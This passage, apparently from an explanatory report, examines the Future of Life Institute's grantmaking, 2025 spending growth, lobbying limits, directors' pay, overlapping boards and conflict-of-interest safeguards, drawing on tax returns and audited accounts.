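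FLI made two grants for Wise Ancestors, totalling about $1.28 million. Wise Ancestors works to conserve species, so these grants do not count as biosecurity funding, which aims to prevent pandemics and the misuse of pathogens. FLI lists "bio-risk" and "biodiversity preservation" as separate interests. No US grant in the 2021–2024 returns has biosecurity as its main purpose.

### Fellowships and research programmes

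FLI announced a $25 million grants programme in June 2021. The Future of Life Institute Podcast described it as a multi-year programme on "AI existential safety", meaning research to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programme included fellowships named after Buterin for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers.

The fellowships cover a stipend and research costs, plus tuition for PhD students. FLI chose three PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher in 2023, then two of each in 2024. In 2024 it also launched a PhD fellowship on AI governance in the US and China.

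The returns do not show what the fellowships cost. None of the twelve US grants in 2024 is for them, and the $125,000 given to individuals that year probably includes contest prizes. FLI presumably pays most of the money to the fellows' universities through a donor-advised fund. No public account shows how much of the $25 million FLI has spent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* page shows that FLI advertised $3 million for its nuclear-war research programme in autumn 2022 and eventually made ten awards, an average of about $300,000 each if it spent the full sum. The winners, announced in 2023, study possible war scenarios, fires in cities, damage to the ozone layer, and the effects on crops and food supplies. At least $619,861 reached their projects through CAF America in 2024, along with an unknown share of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's grant.

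The sixteen $15,000 awards came from two smaller programmes in 2024. Ten, chosen from more than 100 applications, funded studies of how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate. The other six funded designs for international institutions to govern advanced AI. Legal Priorities and Metagov appear to have received two of these six, since the amounts and purposes in the return match the programme's.

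FLI does not accept unsolicited funding requests. In its competitive rounds, it reviews proposals much as it did in 2015. It also joined a 2024 round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for research on computer chips with built-in safeguards, but FLI's annual report does not list the amount it contributed.

### The $26.7 million in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's grants to charitable organisations rose from $7.3 million in 2024 to $26,723,738 in 2025. Its audited accounts do not list the recipients, and as of March 2026 the latest tax return on ProPublica was for 2024. FLI had paid out almost all of the money by the end of 2025, when it owed only $43,000 in grants.

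The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page lists eight grants but not their amounts. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and CARMA received general support, and the Foresight Institute received money to expand its Existential Hope programme. Another grant supports the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. The other four, aimed at wider audiences, fund a journalistic investigation of the AI industry, digital content from the media company HITRECORD, a faith-based initiative in Utah, and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project.

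FLI made other grants through open competitions. It offered up to $4 million through its programme on AI and the concentration of power and made thirteen awards, including grants for reporting by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and for research at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The second review of applications began on 31 October 2024, and none of the recipients FLI names is in its 2024 return, so FLI probably paid many of these awards in 2025. FLI also planned to announce decisions in June 2025 for a programme to engage the public and particular social groups on AI, according to Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*.

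Even if the power-concentration programme used its full $4 million in 2025, $22.7 million would still have no published breakdown. Some of that could be another payment into a donor-advised fund. A large transfer to a related organisation is less likely, because auditors normally require organisations to disclose such transactions, and the accounts mention grants received from related organisations but none made to them.

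### The Nya Dagbladet proposal

In January 2023 the Swedish anti-racism magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish news site widely described as far-right. FLI says it never paid the money. The offer was one of its most criticised grant decisions, and critics asked why FLI had considered the proposal at all and how it had got as far as a letter of intent.

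FLI responded on 18 January in "Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal". It said it had rejected the proposal after looking further into the recipient and had paid nothing, though this does not answer the criticism of its early checks.

A tax return can't settle the matter, because Form 990 lists grants made, not offers withdrawn. Under its accounting policy, FLI records a grant when it makes an unconditional promise, or when the recipient has substantially met any conditions. A letter of intent that still depends on further checks would not normally qualify. Even if FLI had paid the foundation directly, the public return would probably have shown only a sum for Europe, without naming the foundation.

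## FLI's own spending, pay and board

FLI spent $19.5 million on its own work in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024 and more than seven times as much as in 2021. Marketing and outside advisers account for two thirds of the increase in 2025. FLI's board has consisted of its five founders since the early years. FLI paid none of them before 2021 but has since paid three.

### Spending outside grants

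FLI spent about $2.5 million on things other than grants in 2021. This rose to $6.3 million in 2022, according to its financial statement. Its audited accounts for 2023 and 2024 and its accounts for 2025 give a breakdown.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | $960,938 | $1,861,938 | $5,794,889 |
| Payroll | $2,588,551 | $3,563,277 | $5,018,628 |
| Legal and professional fees | $1,903,783 | $2,032,368 | $4,367,086 |
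| Contracts and awards | $657,760 | $1,185,295 | $1,998,920 |
| Travel and events | $490,601 | $854,702 | $1,721,781 |
| Everything else | $516,848 | $638,853 | $566,720 |
| **Total** | **$7,118,481** | **$10,136,433** | **$19,468,024** |

Marketing grew sixfold in two years and overtook payroll as the largest item. Most of it is probably advertising, because the 2024 return lists the same amount, to within a dollar, as advertising. FLI has not published a breakdown of its 2025 campaigns. Its accounts include a single figure for marketing, which its finances page lists as "media and outreach".

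Little of the money listed under "legal and professional fees" goes to lawyers. Five items in the 2024 return, as reproduced by Siviq, add up to that year's $2,032,368: $1,488,598 for consulting, $277,827 for lobbyists, $144,247 for legal work, $112,598 for human resources and $9,098 for managing investments. The 2025 accounts do not show which of these caused the total to double.

### Programmes and contractors in 2024

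FLI breaks down its 2024 spending differently in its tax return and its annual report. The totals agree to within a dollar, but policy spending is $2.3 million higher in the annual report.

| | Tax return | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and prizes | $8,859,251 | $8,447,913 |
| Education and outreach | $3,941,134 | $2,081,512 |
| Policy | $3,045,701 | $5,316,827 |
| Management | $1,552,965 | $1,552,798 |

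The annual report's figure for grants equals the $7,457,618 that FLI paid in grants plus $990,295 for "grant service contracts". The return's figure is $411,338 higher, presumably because it includes staff and other costs of running the grant programmes. The outreach figures differ by $1.86 million, almost exactly the advertising budget, so FLI may have counted its advertising as outreach in the return and as policy work in the annual report.

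Fourteen contractors received more than $100,000 each in 2024. The return names the five largest, which together received $3.8 million.

| Contractor | Services | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mithril Security | Research and development on secure computing | $1,452,708 |
| Bryson Gillette | Communications | $1,124,927 |
| Dentons US | Strategic and lobbying consulting | $439,130 |
| Worldview Studio | Design and multimedia production | $425,750 |
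| Triangular Group Intelligence | Programme consulting | $367,903 |

Some of these payments may have been for work in 2025, because FLI's prepaid expenses rose from $39,325 to $1,546,252 during the year.

### The limit on lobbying

A US charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the law does not define. Section 501(h) of the tax code lets a charity opt for a set limit on lobbying spending instead, as FLI does. The limit is a percentage of what the charity spends on its exempt purposes, including grants, and the percentage falls as that spending rises. For 2024, FLI's spending of $17,399,051 gives the following result.

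| Portion of spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $15,899,051 | 5% | $794,953 |
| Total before the cap | | $1,019,953 |
| **Limit after the cap** | | **$1,000,000** |

A charity reaches the $1 million cap once it spends $17 million, so FLI's much higher spending in 2025 did not raise its limit. A charity may spend up to a quarter of its limit ($250,000 at the cap) on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular law. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. It can lose its exemption if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150 per cent of the combined limits.

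FLI has stayed well below these limits.

| Year | Lobbying reported | Limit | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $89,004 | $953,289 | 9% |
| 2022 | $293,683 | $1,000,000 | 29% |
| 2023 | $377,752 | $965,886 | 39% |
| 2024 | $401,201 | $1,000,000 | 40% |
| **Total** | **$1,161,640** | **$3,919,175** | **30%** |

FLI's reported lobbying spending for 2024 was 13 per cent of the policy spending in its return, or 8 per cent of the higher figure in its annual report. Much of the gap between lobbying and policy spending is due to the legal definition of lobbying. Direct lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation when communicating with legislators or with officials who help write laws. Balanced research, general discussion of a problem and most contact with agencies about regulations do not count.

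Much of FLI's policy work in 2024 fell outside this definition. It published a guide to the EU's AI Act, which had already become law, convened a panel of experts to grade the safety practices of six AI companies, and wrote a handbook on autonomous weapons for diplomats. Its support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, is a clearer case of lobbying, at least where FLI gave legislators its view. In Europe, FLI reported $1,573,199 for policy work and $36,665 for lobbying.

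The reported total also depends on how FLI classifies its spending. Dentons alone received more than FLI's reported lobbying total, so FLI must have treated part of that contract as strategic advice or as payment for another year. FLI spent $1.9 million on advertising in 2024 and reported no grassroots lobbying. Both figures can be correct only if the adverts did not urge people to contact legislators about particular bills.

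### Directors and their pay

Max Tegmark is president of the board, Anthony Aguirre is executive director and treasurer, and Meia Chita-Tegmark is secretary. Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna sit on the board but hold no other office. Aguirre was the first to be paid, in 2021. The figures below come from ProPublica and exclude benefits.

| Year | Aguirre | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
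| 2021 | $62,118 | none | none |
| 2022 | $391,144 | $466,421 | $91,827 |
| 2023 | $466,686 | $409,755, from a related organisation | $27,077 |
| 2024 | $474,839 | $457,840, from a related organisation | none |

Aguirre also received $38,783 in benefits in 2024, for a total of $513,622. FLI's next five highest-paid employees each received between $201,500 and $272,172, including benefits. FLI has never paid Tallinn or Krakovna.

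The source of Tegmark's pay since 2023 is unclear. One possible source is the Beneficial AI Foundation, a charity he leads. Civic Intelligence's *MAX TEGMARK*, a page that collects returns bearing his name, shows $457,840 beside his name in the foundation's 2024 return. However, the site also puts pay from related organisations in that column. For example, it lists his 2022 FLI salary there for Lightcone, which paid him nothing.

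The Beneficial AI Foundation also spent too little to have paid him that much. Grantable lists its 2024 expenses as $670,550, including about $360,000 in grants, which leaves about $310,000 for everything else. FLF is another possibility, since it has paid consulting fees on FLI's behalf, but none of these sources identifies it as the payer.

FLI's 2025 accounts list two payments to unnamed directors, $470,826 through payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees. The payroll payment almost certainly went to Aguirre, whose salary the year before was nearly the same. The accounts describe the consulting only as "various services".

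### Shared boards

Four of FLI's five directors, all except Krakovna, made up the entire boards of both Lightcone and FLF in 2022, when FLI made its large grants to the two organisations. At the end of 2025, Aguirre was still on both boards and was also on those of Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust.

The law requires some of this overlap because FLI and Lightcone are supporting organisations of FLF. But the overlap also meant that no separate group of directors had to approve these transfers.

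FLI's 2024 return discloses that the "board president and treasurer have a family relationship". This refers to Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who are married, according to FLF's 2022 return, reproduced by Civic Intelligence. The wording appears outdated, because Chita-Tegmark was treasurer until 2022 and is now secretary.

Organisations also report on Form 990 how many of their directors are independent. A director is generally not independent if the organisation or a related one employs them, or pays them more than $10,000 as a contractor. Certain transactions with a director or the director's family also rule out independence.

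| Return | Directors | Counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| FLF, 2022 | 4 | 4 |
| FLI, 2024 | 5 | 2 |

FLI's two independent directors are probably Tallinn and Krakovna, since the other three are Aguirre, Tegmark and Tegmark's wife. Lightcone and FLF had the same four directors in 2022 but gave different answers about how many were independent. FLF's answer looks like a mistake, because its return lists FLI as a related organisation and FLI paid three of the four directors that year.

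### Grants to organisations that directors lead

FLI and Lightcone have both funded charities that FLI's directors lead or help to govern. Kindora lists Lightcone's grants under 2026, but they must date from 2023 and 2024. They include the $21,050,000 that FLI received in 2024 and the $4,250,000 it received in 2023, which confirms that Lightcone gave the 2023 sum.

| Recipient | Director's role | Grants from FLI | Grants from Lightcone, 2023–2024 |
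|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the News Foundation | Tegmark, president and treasurer | $8.3 million, 2021–2023 | $8.0 million |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Tegmark, president and treasurer | none listed | $1.9 million |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | Tegmark, president | none listed | $40,000 |
| Wise Ancestors | Aguirre, board member by the end of 2025 | $1.28 million, 2022 and 2024 | none listed |

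The three charities led by Tegmark received about $18.2 million in all. Lightcone's grants made up $1.89 million of the Beneficial AI Foundation's $1.99 million in revenue for 2023 and 2024. The foundation owed FLI $163,034 at the end of 2025 for payroll and other shared costs. Improve the News reported no pay for Tegmark in its returns for 2020 to 2023.

The case of Wise Ancestors is less clear, because the accounts do not include the date Aguirre joined its board. He may have joined after FLI made the grants.

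FLI's 2022 return also disclosed what ProPublica calls "conflict of interest transactions". The label covers loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, their families or businesses they control, according to ProPublica's page on an unrelated charity, *Cyber Future Foundation*. Charities give the details on Schedule L, but ProPublica's summary for FLI does not itemise the transactions. One may have been the $91,827 paid to Chita-Tegmark, since payments to an officer's family can fall under these rules. FLI answered "no" to the questions about such transactions in its 2024 return.

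### Safeguards

FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy that covers all five directors. They file annual disclosure statements, which the whole board reviews, and FLI reported that it found no conflicts in 2024. Lightcone also reported none for 2022, even though all its directors sat on FLI's board and FLI was its only donor that year. Neither organisation seems to treat a seat on both boards as a conflict in itself. That is defensible when a director gains nothing personally from a transfer between two charities, but readers can learn little about the overlaps from a report of "no conflicts".

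A subcommittee of independent directors sets pay at FLI, so Aguirre and Tegmark don't set their own. It considers salaries for similar jobs at US nonprofits of comparable size and what people earned in their previous jobs. But FLI had only two independent directors in 2024, both of whom had co-founded it with Aguirre and Tegmark.

Independent accountants audit FLI every year. They approved the 2025 accounts without reservations, but gave no opinion on how well FLI's internal controls work. The audit also discloses Aguirre's other board seats, payments to directors and balances with related organisations.

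FLI also refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It says on its finances page that Tallinn is a past donor who takes part in decisions as one of five directors, and that no other donor influences its positions. Outsiders cannot fully check the last claim without donors' names. Outside donors have little financial leverage now that Lightcone supplies nearly all of FLI's revenue.
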